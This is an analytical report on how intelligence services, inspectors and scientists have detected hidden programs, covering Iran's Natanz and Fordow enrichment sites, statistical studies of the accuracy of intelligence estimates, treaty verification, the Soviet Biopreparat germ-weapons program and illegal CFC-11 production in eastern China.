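Lewis also cites the journalist Ron Suskind's report that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of Khan's network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify the network's customers. If the report is right, analysts may have had good reason to expect a centrifuge plant before they saw two enormous excavations at Natanz.

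Natanz was therefore identified between late 2001 and mid-2002, roughly one to two and a half years after construction began and about fifteen years after the first purchases in 1987. Several governments had been telling the IAEA since the early 1990s that Iran might be doing undeclared nuclear work, but inspectors could not check suspected sites unless Iran let them in.

Iran told the IAEA about Natanz in September 2002, and ElBaradei visited in February 2003 and found it more advanced than the agency had realized, according to the Arms Control Association. The pilot plant already had more than 100 centrifuges and was due to start in June 2003, ten months after the press conference. Iran planned to begin installing machines in the commercial plant in early 2005 and eventually to have more than 50,000. The work took longer than planned, partly because Iran suspended enrichment from late 2003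 to January 2006 during negotiations. The commercial plant began operating in February 2007, more than four years after the US government had recognized what it was.

### Fordow

Once inspectors were visiting Natanz, Iran could not easily make bomb material there unnoticed. American officials reasoned that it would build a second, secret plant if it wanted a weapon. One of them said at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that intelligence services had been looking for such a plant for several years. In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near Qom, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Officials told Fox News that satellite images of digging were another clue (*U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*).

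Establishing what was inside took about three more years. Some analysts were sure that the site was nuclear, while others warned that it could be a decoy to distract from work elsewhere. A French security consultant told TIME that the doubts faded as allies pooled their information and the Americans learned more from hacked Iranian computers. According to U.S. government talking points, only the most senior officials of Iran's own atomic energy organization knew about the site, so there were few potential informants. American agencies did not reach high confidence that it was an enrichment plant until early 2009. When officials said in September 2009 that they had known about the facility "for several years," they were counting from when they began watching it.

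On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a new enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's existence. An official at that day's briefing said Iran had learned that the secret was compromised, but the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, prepared for the same announcement, says "We do not know" when addressing why Iran came forward. An article on Common Dreams (2009) offers another explanation, that Iran built the plant as a hedge against an American air attack and disclosed it when that threat seemed to recede.

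Inspectors who visited in October found space for about 3,000 centrifuges and much of the piping in place, but no centrifuges. American agencies estimated that the plant could make about one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year and could not start before 2010. Iran planned to start enriching there in 2011 and did so late that year.

The detection lag depends on which start date is right.

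| Source of the date | Start of the project | Lag until early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Second half of 2007 | One to two years |
| United States | 2006 | Two to three years |
| Institute for Science and International Security, in 2009 | June 2006 to June 2007 | About two to three years |
| The same institute, from the archive seized in 2018 | As early as 2002 | Six to seven years |

Iran had a legal reason to prefer a late start date. In 2003 it had accepted the IAEA's 1992 rule on early reporting of new plants, but in March 2007 it announced that it no longer felt bound by the rule. Starting construction after that announcement would look less like a breach, though the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) treats the duty as still in force. Iran's date is also slightly too late to fit the satellite images. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction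 Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) points out that construction materials were already on the site in mid-June 2007.

The larger disagreement is about the original purpose of tunnels that Iran dug at Fordow between 2002 and 2004. Brannan thought they might have had another purpose before Iran's atomic energy organization chose the site for an enrichment plant. His institute changed its view after Israel seized a large collection of Iranian nuclear weapons files in early 2018. Albright, Pabian and Stricker report in *Summary of Report* that the files include a photograph, taken in 2004 or earlier, of the site's support buildings, and tunnel diagrams that match the entrances at Fordow. Other documents describe a plant, code-named Al Ghadir, that would enrich low-enriched uranium to weapons grade.

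This is good evidence that Iran meant the tunnels for enrichment from the beginning. But the files contain nothing about what happened to the plant after 2003, and Brannan's satellite images show little or no progress between June 2004 and June 2006. A seven-year lag would therefore include about two years when there may have been little new to see.

In October 2009, inspectors at Fordow also saw work that suggested a military purpose. In one of the two centrifuge halls, workers were removing all the piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. Several inspectors suspected that the hall had been designed for weapons-grade material, which needs smaller containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction. Albright and colleagues find this convincing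 but acknowledge that not everyone does and that some evidence contradicts it.

### The sites nobody found

The captured files also allow a rough check on how much outsiders had missed. They cover the Amad Plan, Iran's program in the early 2000s to build five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. In Albright and Burkhard's *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure*, the plan has 20 main sites, sorted by what Western intelligence and the IAEA knew before 2018:

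- Nine were completely unknown as Amad sites.
- Three were partly known, but not their locations.
- Seven were known by location and by some of their activities.
- One still has no known location or described activity.

Albright and Burkhard describe about half of the sites as unknown, but that share depends on how they classify the sites. They count Fordow as missed because nobody knew that it had begun as part of Amad, even though Western governments had exposed it as an enrichment plant in 2009. If Fordow counts as found, the number of missed sites falls to eight, or 40 percent. If Fordow and every site without a known location count as missed, the number rises to 13, or 65 percent.

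The true number of misses could be higher, because Iran may have had sites that do not appear in the files, and the count leaves out possible stores of equipment and documents. It could also be lower, because Albright and Burkhard work outside government and cannot know everything that intelligence services kept secret. Another reason for caution is that Israel, which strongly opposed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, controlled access to the files. The count also gives a workshop the same weight as an enrichment plant.

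Physical evidence supports some of this account. In 2019 the IAEA began investigating four undeclared sites. Iran Watch lists undeclared uranium at all four, including a pilot plant for processing uranium at Varamin. By then Iran had demolished or cleaned up much of what had stood there.

The count is useful because it starts from the program's own records, which include sites that nobody had found. It also shows that outsiders can recognize a program while missing many of its parts. American intelligence had concluded by 2007 that Iran stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003, but it still did not know about roughly half of the main sites. Two of the sites that Albright and Burkhard count as missed, Fordow and a tunnel complex called Shahid Boroujerdi, were visible in commercial satellite images, but nobody had connected them with Amad.

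Size probably explains much of the difference. Natanz and Fordow required years of digging and thousands of specialized machines, while a workshop can occupy an ordinary building and close within a few years. When Iran reorganized Amad in 2003, work stopped at some sites, which ended most of the activity that might have revealed them. Iran may also have learned from being caught. The Institute for Science and International Security (2020) suggests that the exposure of Fordow prompted Iran to gut a former uranium metal workshop in 2010 or 2011.

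Missing the workshops mattered less while Iran had no highly enriched uranium, because Iran could not make a bomb without it. Finding the two plants gave governments a way to constrain enrichment, which the rest of the weapons work depended on.

### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, Iran had done most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. The IAEA estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By the formula above, taking it from 60 to 90 percent requires only about 1 percent of the work of starting from natural uranium. In principle, a single cascade of 164 old centrifuges could finish enough for one bomb within months, so a hidden plant could now be far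 smaller than Fordow and still produce material for a weapon.

Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the strikes had targeted.

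The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. They also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or said what happened to the highly enriched stock. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location.

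Observers could still follow activity on the surface. American intelligence sources told CNN in June 2026 that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining access points around its enriched uranium, according to *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). If they were right, American agencies had a good idea of where at least part of the stock was, but knowing its location does not replace measuring it. ynet's *העבודות באתר האיראני הסודי, והחשש* (2026) reports that satellite images also showed construction continuing at an underground site known as Pickaxe Mountain. Some observers feared that it was a nuclear plant nearing completion, but Iran had never let inspectors inside. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr.

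## How often intelligence services have tracked nuclear programs correctly

Israel, Iraq and Iran are well-known cases partly because intelligence services made serious mistakes about them, so they are a poor guide to how often those services get nuclear programs right. A few researchers have compared large sets of old estimates with what countries turned out to be doing. They found that the services did better than these three cases suggest, although many of the correct estimates were judgments that a country would not seek a bomb.

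### Scoring old estimates

Alexander Bollfrass, a political scientist, spent several years in government archives comparing how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. He summarized the results for Good Authority, a political science website for general readers. American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, with the Americans ahead. Continental European services were wrong in half of their estimates. That figure seems to be based on the two German services, although *Alex Bollfrass*, a Wilson Center profile from his time as a doctoral student, also lists Sweden and Switzerland. Bollfrass does not explain in the summary how he scored the estimates, so it is unclear, for example, how far an estimate could miss a date and still count as correct.

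When the services were wrong, they usually underestimated how advanced a program was. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. If that ratio holds for the American and British services, fewer than one in a hundred of their estimates were overestimates.

Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs, and for programs that relied heavily on imports, even though foreign suppliers ought to give outsiders more chances to notice something. American and British intelligence watched A.Q. Khan start out as a buyer of nuclear goods and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Estimates tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. Bollfrass thinks inspectors help even when they only check the accounts of declared plants, because their presence makes secret work harder to hide. The pattern spans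 many countries, so it stands even though inspections did not help much in Iraq in the 1980s.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers fewer estimates but uses an explicit scoring rule. It examines 199 judgments American intelligence made between 1957 and 1966 about whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons, usually within ten years. A judgment counts as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened, or worse than even odds and it did not. Another 54 judgments were too vague to score because they used words like "could" or "might". Of the rest, 78 percent were correct.

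This average includes a sharp improvement, from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960. In 1957 and 1958, events that analysts treated as certain happened only 43 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent in the 1960s. The study attributes the change to analysts learning from their early failures. New technology is a less likely explanation. Estimates improved for the European allies and Japan, but the Corona spy satellites, which the United States introduced in 1959, mostly photographed other countries, according to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

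The two studies probably differ because Bollfrass looked at how well services followed a program's progress, while the other study scored predictions of what governments would decide. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes an American record of overestimating some programs and underestimating others.

### Why a high score can hide missed projects

The share of an intelligence service's estimates that were correct is a poor guide to the share of projects it found, unless one also knows how many of the correct answers were "no". For example, if five of 100 countries had secret bomb programs, a service that reported no program in any of the 100 would be right 95 percent of the time without having found a single program.

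The appendix contains enough data to separate the two for the American judgments of 1957 to 1966. It gives the number of correct predictions that a country would seek weapons and the number of correct predictions that a country would not. The other shares can be calculated from those counts.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 21 of 43 (49%) | 135 of 156 (87%) |
| Country sought weapons, and analysts had predicted it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
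| Country did not seek weapons, but analysts had predicted that it would | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

Accuracy rose by almost 40 percentage points, but analysts were no better at anticipating the countries that did seek weapons. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the 1950s, analysts repeatedly expected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany to seek the bomb, and in the 1960s they mostly stopped making that mistake.

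The 77 percent is a share of judgments, not a detection rate, and a single long program can appear in the table many times. The table includes 18 judgments about India, 15 about China and 11 about Israel. The estimates covered only countries that analysts had thought to consider. They also concerned intentions, which a service can judge correctly while missing an important plant. Nine of the 11 judgments about Israel were correct, but in roughly the same years American visitors to Dimona failed to find its reprocessing plant.

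The table also shows a different balance of errors from Bollfrass's. In the 1960s, analysts failed to predict 13 cases and wrongly predicted eight, a ratio of less than two to one. Underestimates were still more common, but by how much depends on whether one scores a government's intentions or its technical progress.

### False alarms and Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. It was based partly on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes, which some analysts believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after an absence of almost four years, and in early March 2003 they reported no evidence of a revived program. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. American search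 teams then spent more than a year looking and concluded that Iraq had not restarted the program after 1991.

Bollfrass regards this as a major exception because American intelligence so rarely overestimates a country's nuclear potential. The improvement around 1960 shows that a service can reduce false alarms without missing more real programs. In Iraq, however, missing most of the program before 1991 seems to have encouraged a later overestimate.

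False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when real projects are rare. In the 1960s sample, more than a third of the judgments concerned countries that did seek weapons, so 43 of the 51 predictions that a country would do so were right. If only five countries in 100 had been seeking weapons, equally skilled analysts would have correctly flagged about four of them and wrongly flagged seven or eight of the other 95. About two out of three alarms would then have been false, even though analysts were wrong about only 8 percent of the countries that weren't seeking weapons.

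This arithmetic makes it valuable to be able to check a suspicion. Inspectors did so in Iraq, and they were right. But they had only a few months on the ground, and it is hard to prove that a large country has no hidden program.

### What treaty inspections caught

The record is somewhat easier to assess for treaties, because their text defines what counts as a violation. Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, although weaker, earlier systems did fail.

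The early IAEA safeguards have the worst record. Inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from one of them. But seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities without the inspectors noticing, and the agency also missed Yugoslav research and South Korean purchases. Inspectors working under the early rules caught a violation while the program was still active only in North Korea, which they found had separated more plutonium than it admitted. None of the seven acquired a weapon while still in the treaty, though North Korea did so after withdrawing.

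The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted after the failure in Iraq, has had very few tests. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program while applying it. Baker counts the discovery of undeclared uranium there as a success, although the inspectors had tips from other governments and nobody has established how long the activity went unnoticed. The agency is also slow to clear countries that cooperate. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that applied both the protocol and the older safeguards.

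A clean record based on so few attempts is weak evidence. If a system caught three out of three attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63 percent, because a system with that miss rate would catch all three about one time in twenty.

Baker acknowledges that the record leaves out well-kept secrets but doubts that many programs of this size remain hidden. States that build a bomb usually want others to know, for deterrence and prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. This argument is weaker for programs that were abandoned partway, because those governments would have less reason to disclose them. Even among the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, two, Israel and South Africa, did not announce them at the time.

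There is stronger evidence that monitoring for nuclear tests is reliable. An international network designed to have 300 sensor stations picks up sound waves, ground tremors and airborne particles from explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. North Korea announced those tests, which confirms the detections but also means it was not trying to hide them. The Vela incident, a possible test that outsiders recorded in 1979 before the network existed, remains unresolved.

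The arms limitation treaties fall somewhere in between. Twenty-six years after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate but finds the timing hard to interpret.

### How much a country could hide

A finished bomb is much easier to hide than the industry that made it. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) considers both problems, assuming countries have agreed to declare all their weapons and material. Its numerical estimates are for existing stocks.

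They depend on how precisely inspectors can reconstruct what a country has produced. Suppose a country owns 100 tons of plutonium and inspectors can estimate that figure to within 2 tons, with 95 percent confidence. They would raise an alarm only if the country declared at least 2 tons less than their own estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of escaping detection is

Φ[1.96 × (1 − h/u)],

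where h is the hidden amount, u is the uncertainty of 2 tons and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A country that hid 0.4 tons would have a 94 percent chance of getting away with it. For 2 tons the chance falls to 50 percent, and for 4 tons to less than 3 percent. A country that wanted to be confident of escaping could therefore hide only about a fifth of the uncertainty.

The National Academies estimated that audits of nuclear material have an uncertainty of at least 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium. With that much uncertainty, Russia and the United States could each hide enough material from auditors for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan for one or two at most. The actual odds of detection would be better because the calculation leaves out spies, satellites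 and defectors.

Inspectors can remain uncertain about a nuclear program even when the government cooperates, as South Africa's did. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and gave the IAEA its production records, access to any relevant site and interviews with former staff. Inspectors could still account for its highly enriched uranium only to within about 5 percent, or 25 kilograms, which the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb.

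The National Academies give no such figure for new production, but they judge that a complete secret program would very probably be discovered over time. They base this judgment partly on the program's size. A reactor that made enough plutonium for ten bombs a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared satellites could detect. Reprocessing its fuel would release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that air samplers could pick up more than 100 kilometers away unless the operators froze it out of the exhaust.

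A centrifuge plant of similar output would draw only about 300 kilowatts and, like Iran's plants, would leak too little for air sampling to detect it across a large region. The National Academies put more weight on the people involved, estimating that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people, any one of whom could reveal the program. South Africa's weapons program employed about 1,000 people in total, though never more than 300 at once.

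### Programs that began in secret

The National Academies also reviewed the American record country by country. They concluded that in every known case, the United States had learned of the weapons program fairly early and well before the first bomb. This record excludes any program still hidden, and the standard for success is generous. They counted Iraq as a success because the United States identified and destroyed key facilities in 1991, but American planners bombed the main enrichment plant without knowing what it was.

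Some other successes were partial. American analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first nuclear test, but thought it would not be ready for three more years. India's 1974 test came as a surprise, although the United States had known for years that India could conduct one.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) made a broader count in *Almost nuclear*, which introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset. They looked for every enrichment and reprocessing plant built between 1939 and 2012 in the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor. They found plants in 31 countries, 21 of which had built at least one in secret, meaning that work began without the international community knowing about it. The original dataset had 241 plants, and Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) has 253.

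Secret construction was therefore normal among countries that acquired this technology. However, Fuhrmann and Tkach counted countries with secret plants rather than the plants, and they did not record when outsiders found each one. They also required two independent sources before including a plant, so their data leave out any that are still hidden. They suspect that any such plants are mostly recent ones in countries already under suspicion.

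The table shows how discoveries varied across six countries. Its dates are approximate, and "recognition" means that outsiders had understood the program's military purpose or the nature of its main plant.

| Country | Start | Recognition | Main source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Early 1970s | Mid-1970s | Foreign purchases and stolen centrifuge technology |
| South Africa | Early 1970s | 1977 | Soviet satellite images of a test site |
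| Argentina | 1979 | 1983 | The government's own announcement |
| Libya | 1995 | 2003 | Intelligence on A.Q. Khan's supply network |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside the reactor building |
| North Korea | Around 1980 | By 1989 | Satellite images |

The entries for Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea mostly follow the National Academies' review. No single discovery stands out for Pakistan, so the table lists the activity that led the United States to cut off aid. Argentina's start date is the year construction began on its secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, according to *nl_1.2_df*, a published copy of the latency dataset. The plant began operating in 1987, four years after the announcement. Libya's start date is the year it later gave for reviving its nuclear work.

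American officials said in 2008 that Syria had begun building a nuclear reactor around 2001, and that they had not become confident of its purpose until 2007. The case casts doubt on the National Academies' 2005 claim that plutonium production was practically impossible to hide. The heat expected to reveal the reactor would have appeared only once it was running, and Israel bombed it before then.

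In every case where a country built a bomb, intelligence services recognized the program before the first bomb was built. But Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite years of warning. Libya gave up its program under American and British pressure, and Argentina abandoned its own.

### A forecast built on assumed detection rates

None of these studies measures the chance that outsiders will find a secret program in a given year, so any forecast of how new technology will change that chance has to start from an assumption. Allison and Herzog (2025) make such a forecast in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They expect AI to help both governments that hide nuclear work and those that look for it.

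Their model gives each side a score. The detectors start at 50 and the hiders at 20, and the chance of detection depends on the gap:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)),

where the gap is the hiders' score minus the detectors'. The hiders' score grows smoothly as AI and manufacturing improve, while the detectors' score rises in occasional jumps. With 0.05 secret attempts a year, the model produces 0.17 undetected attempts per decade if AI progress is slow. If the hiders' capabilities double every seven months until they approach a ceiling, it produces 0.40. A large early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk in the slow case and barely changes it in the fast one.

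Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem rather than a prediction, and the detection rates are assumptions. They chose the slope of 0.4 to match an IAEA target of about 90 percent for detecting the diversion of material from sites under inspection. The agency has a good record at those sites, but the target does not cover secret sites, where its early safeguards repeatedly failed. The formula also does not reproduce the target at the model's own starting point, where a gap of 30 points in the detectors' favor gives a detection chance of more than 99.99 percent.

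The rate of attempts has a similar weakness. Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced countries each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret program. As a check, they count four secret efforts that outsiders uncovered between 1991 and 2024, remove two that began before 1991, and get 0.06 a year. But this is a rate of discoveries, so if outsiders had found only half of the programs, the true rate of attempts would be about 0.12. The results are also sensitive to the minimum chance of detection. Raising it from 10 to 15 percent halves the expected number of undetected attempts in the scenarios with the fastest AI progress.

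## Soviet biological weapons and illegal CFC-11 production

In the 1970s the Soviet Union built a network of germ-weapons laboratories and factories behind a civilian front. Some forty years later, factories in China secretly made CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, after a worldwide ban on its production took effect. Both activities broke treaties that relied on members to report honestly. A defector exposed the Soviet network, and another defector helped expose Iraq's nuclear program in 1991. Scientists discovered the CFC-11 production by measuring clean air in places such as Hawaii, thousands of kilometers from the factories.

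### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and signed immediately. In 1973 and 1974, Soviet leaders secretly created Biopreparat to bring modern genetics into their existing germ weapons program. Biopreparat was officially a civilian agency for vaccines and medicines, and it did make some.

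Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the organization employed about 30,000 people at its peak, at roughly 40 sites. He estimated that the whole Soviet program, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000. Scientists at Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria such as plague, and those at Koltsovo in Siberia worked on viruses, including smallpox. Alibek had run a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that he said could make about 300 tons of anthrax agent in less than a year during wartime. These numbers are one insider's recollection, but later Western visits and Russian admissions support his general account.

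American satellites photographed suspicious sites early on, and the *Boston Globe* reported on them in September 1975. The pictures could not show what the sites were for, because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons uses much the same fermenters, dryers and cold stores as one that makes vaccines or animal feed. The treaty also allows work on dangerous microbes for protective purposes, so a violation depends on quantities and intentions, which satellite pictures cannot show. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

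### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and KGB officers confiscated hospital records. Reports reached the West through Soviet emigrants within months, and in March 1980 the American government publicly asked for an explanation.

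The official story lasted more than a decade, partly because it was plausible. Livestock in the region did catch anthrax, and people can catch it from meat. American intelligence analysts thought the victims had inhaled the spores, but they had no tissue samples. When Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States in 1988, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a prominent supporter of the treaty, found it credible.

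Evidence from people in the city settled the dispute. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the authorities, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to interview survivors and the families of the dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers south from Compound 19, the direction the wind had blown on 2 April. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometers away. Bad meat could hardly have produced this pattern. The team estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

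Proof in 1979 would still not have exposed Biopreparat, because Compound 19 belonged to the defense ministry.

### A defector and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to France. By most accounts, he described a program about ten times as large as Western intelligence had estimated. Britain and the United States raised this privately with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had prepared the laboratories for the visit, but the team still saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, such as chambers for testing explosives.

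In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, admitted that the program had existed. He banned further work in April, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September Russia agreed to allow more visits, but these stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories.

The detection lag depends on whether outsiders had to recognize the Soviet weapons program or Biopreparat's part in it. In 1984, about ten years after Biopreparat was founded, the American government formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive germ-weapons program. Western governments did not understand Biopreparat's part in it until late 1989, 15 or 16 years after the founding. By then the Stepnogorsk plant could already produce anthrax in quantity, so the discovery gave no warning time.

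### Can tens of thousands of people keep a secret?

Biopreparat is strong evidence against the claim, often made, that a project with tens of thousands of staff is bound to leak, although it had advantages that few employers have. Its scientists could rarely travel abroad and had no free press to talk to, and the KGB watched them. Managers also told most employees only what they needed for their own jobs, so many could have described a building or a bacterial culture but not its purpose.

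The number of people who understand a project therefore matters more than the number who work on it. Suppose each person who understands it has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of telling an outsider who believes them. With 15,000 such people, the chance of no leak in 15 years is less than one in a billion. With 500, it is 47 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a project with a very large workforce can go many years without a leak if few of its workers understand it.

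Outsiders suspected a weapons program from 1975, and emigrants reported the Sverdlovsk deaths within months. But they lacked a source who knew enough to connect the evidence and whom governments had reason to believe.

### Calculating emissions from a slow decline

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to expand insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to end production by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still contain a large stock of CFC-11, called the "bank". The gas leaks out over decades, so emissions could not fall to zero at once.

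CFC-11 has no natural source, and sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2 percent of it each year, as the Associated Press (2018) reported. If scientists know how much nature removes and how fast the concentration is falling, they can calculate how much people must be adding. The simplest version treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed box:

ΔC = E/k − C/τ,

where C is the concentration in parts per trillion (ppt), ΔC is its change over a year, E is the year's emissions in tonnes, and τ is the average lifetime of the gas in years. The last quantity, k, is the number of tonnes that raises the concentration by 1 ppt. It comes to about 22,600 with the constants that Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) use in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*.

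At a CFC-11 concentration of 230 ppt, roughly the level in 2016, and an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, natural processes remove 230/57.5 = 4.0 ppt a year. Emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year add back about 2.4 ppt, so the concentration should fall by 1.6 ppt a year. If the measured fall is only 1.0 ppt, something is adding another 0.6 ppt, or about 14,000 tonnes a year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 1.0 from mid-2015 to mid-2017. They used a three-box model, with one box for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, to estimate that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to about 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes,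 give or take 5,000. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

### Ruling out other explanations

In 2014, Stephen Montzka of NOAA, a US government agency, noticed odd results in air samples he was testing, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*. He suspected a laboratory error, but three different ways of measuring CFC-11 gave the same answer, and a second international network, AGAGE, had also begun to record the slowdown in the gas's decline. In 2016 he presented the slowdown at two scientific conferences, still as an open question.

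His main worry was that the atmosphere had changed. If air moved more slowly between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, less CFC-11 would break down, and the simple calculation would wrongly show new emissions. Montzka and colleagues therefore ran detailed atmospheric models with the actual winds of those years. They found that such changes could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

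Two other observations pointed to real emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, so its concentration is slightly higher there, and after 2012 the gap between the hemispheres widened by 50 percent. In the models, the gap widened only when emissions rose. The autumn air that reaches the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii from eastern Asia had long carried two other industrial gases whose concentrations rose and fell together. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

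Old foam was a possible source, but the share of stored CFC-11 leaking out each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Emissions from demolishing old buildings should also have risen first in rich countries, which had used most of the gas in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

Liu and colleagues still think that old products explain part of the rise. Their model tracks how long foam products last and what happens to them as waste. Assuming no secret production, it gives average emissions of 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2018, with an upper limit of about 56,000, compared with about 69,000 inferred from air measurements. They accept that secret production also took place but believe that others have overestimated it. Their point about waste is reasonable, since nobody has good data on how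 much gas escapes when old foam is crushed or buried. But the extra emissions later stopped within a year or two, and discarded foam would be unlikely to stop leaking that quickly.

### From the atmosphere to the factories

A global calculation cannot locate a source, so scientists used stations close enough to detect plumes of polluted air before they mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues (2019) took measurements from stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, in Japan, and used four models of how winds had carried the gas to trace it back to its source. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global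 rise. Nobody has located the rest, because much of the world is out of range of the stations.

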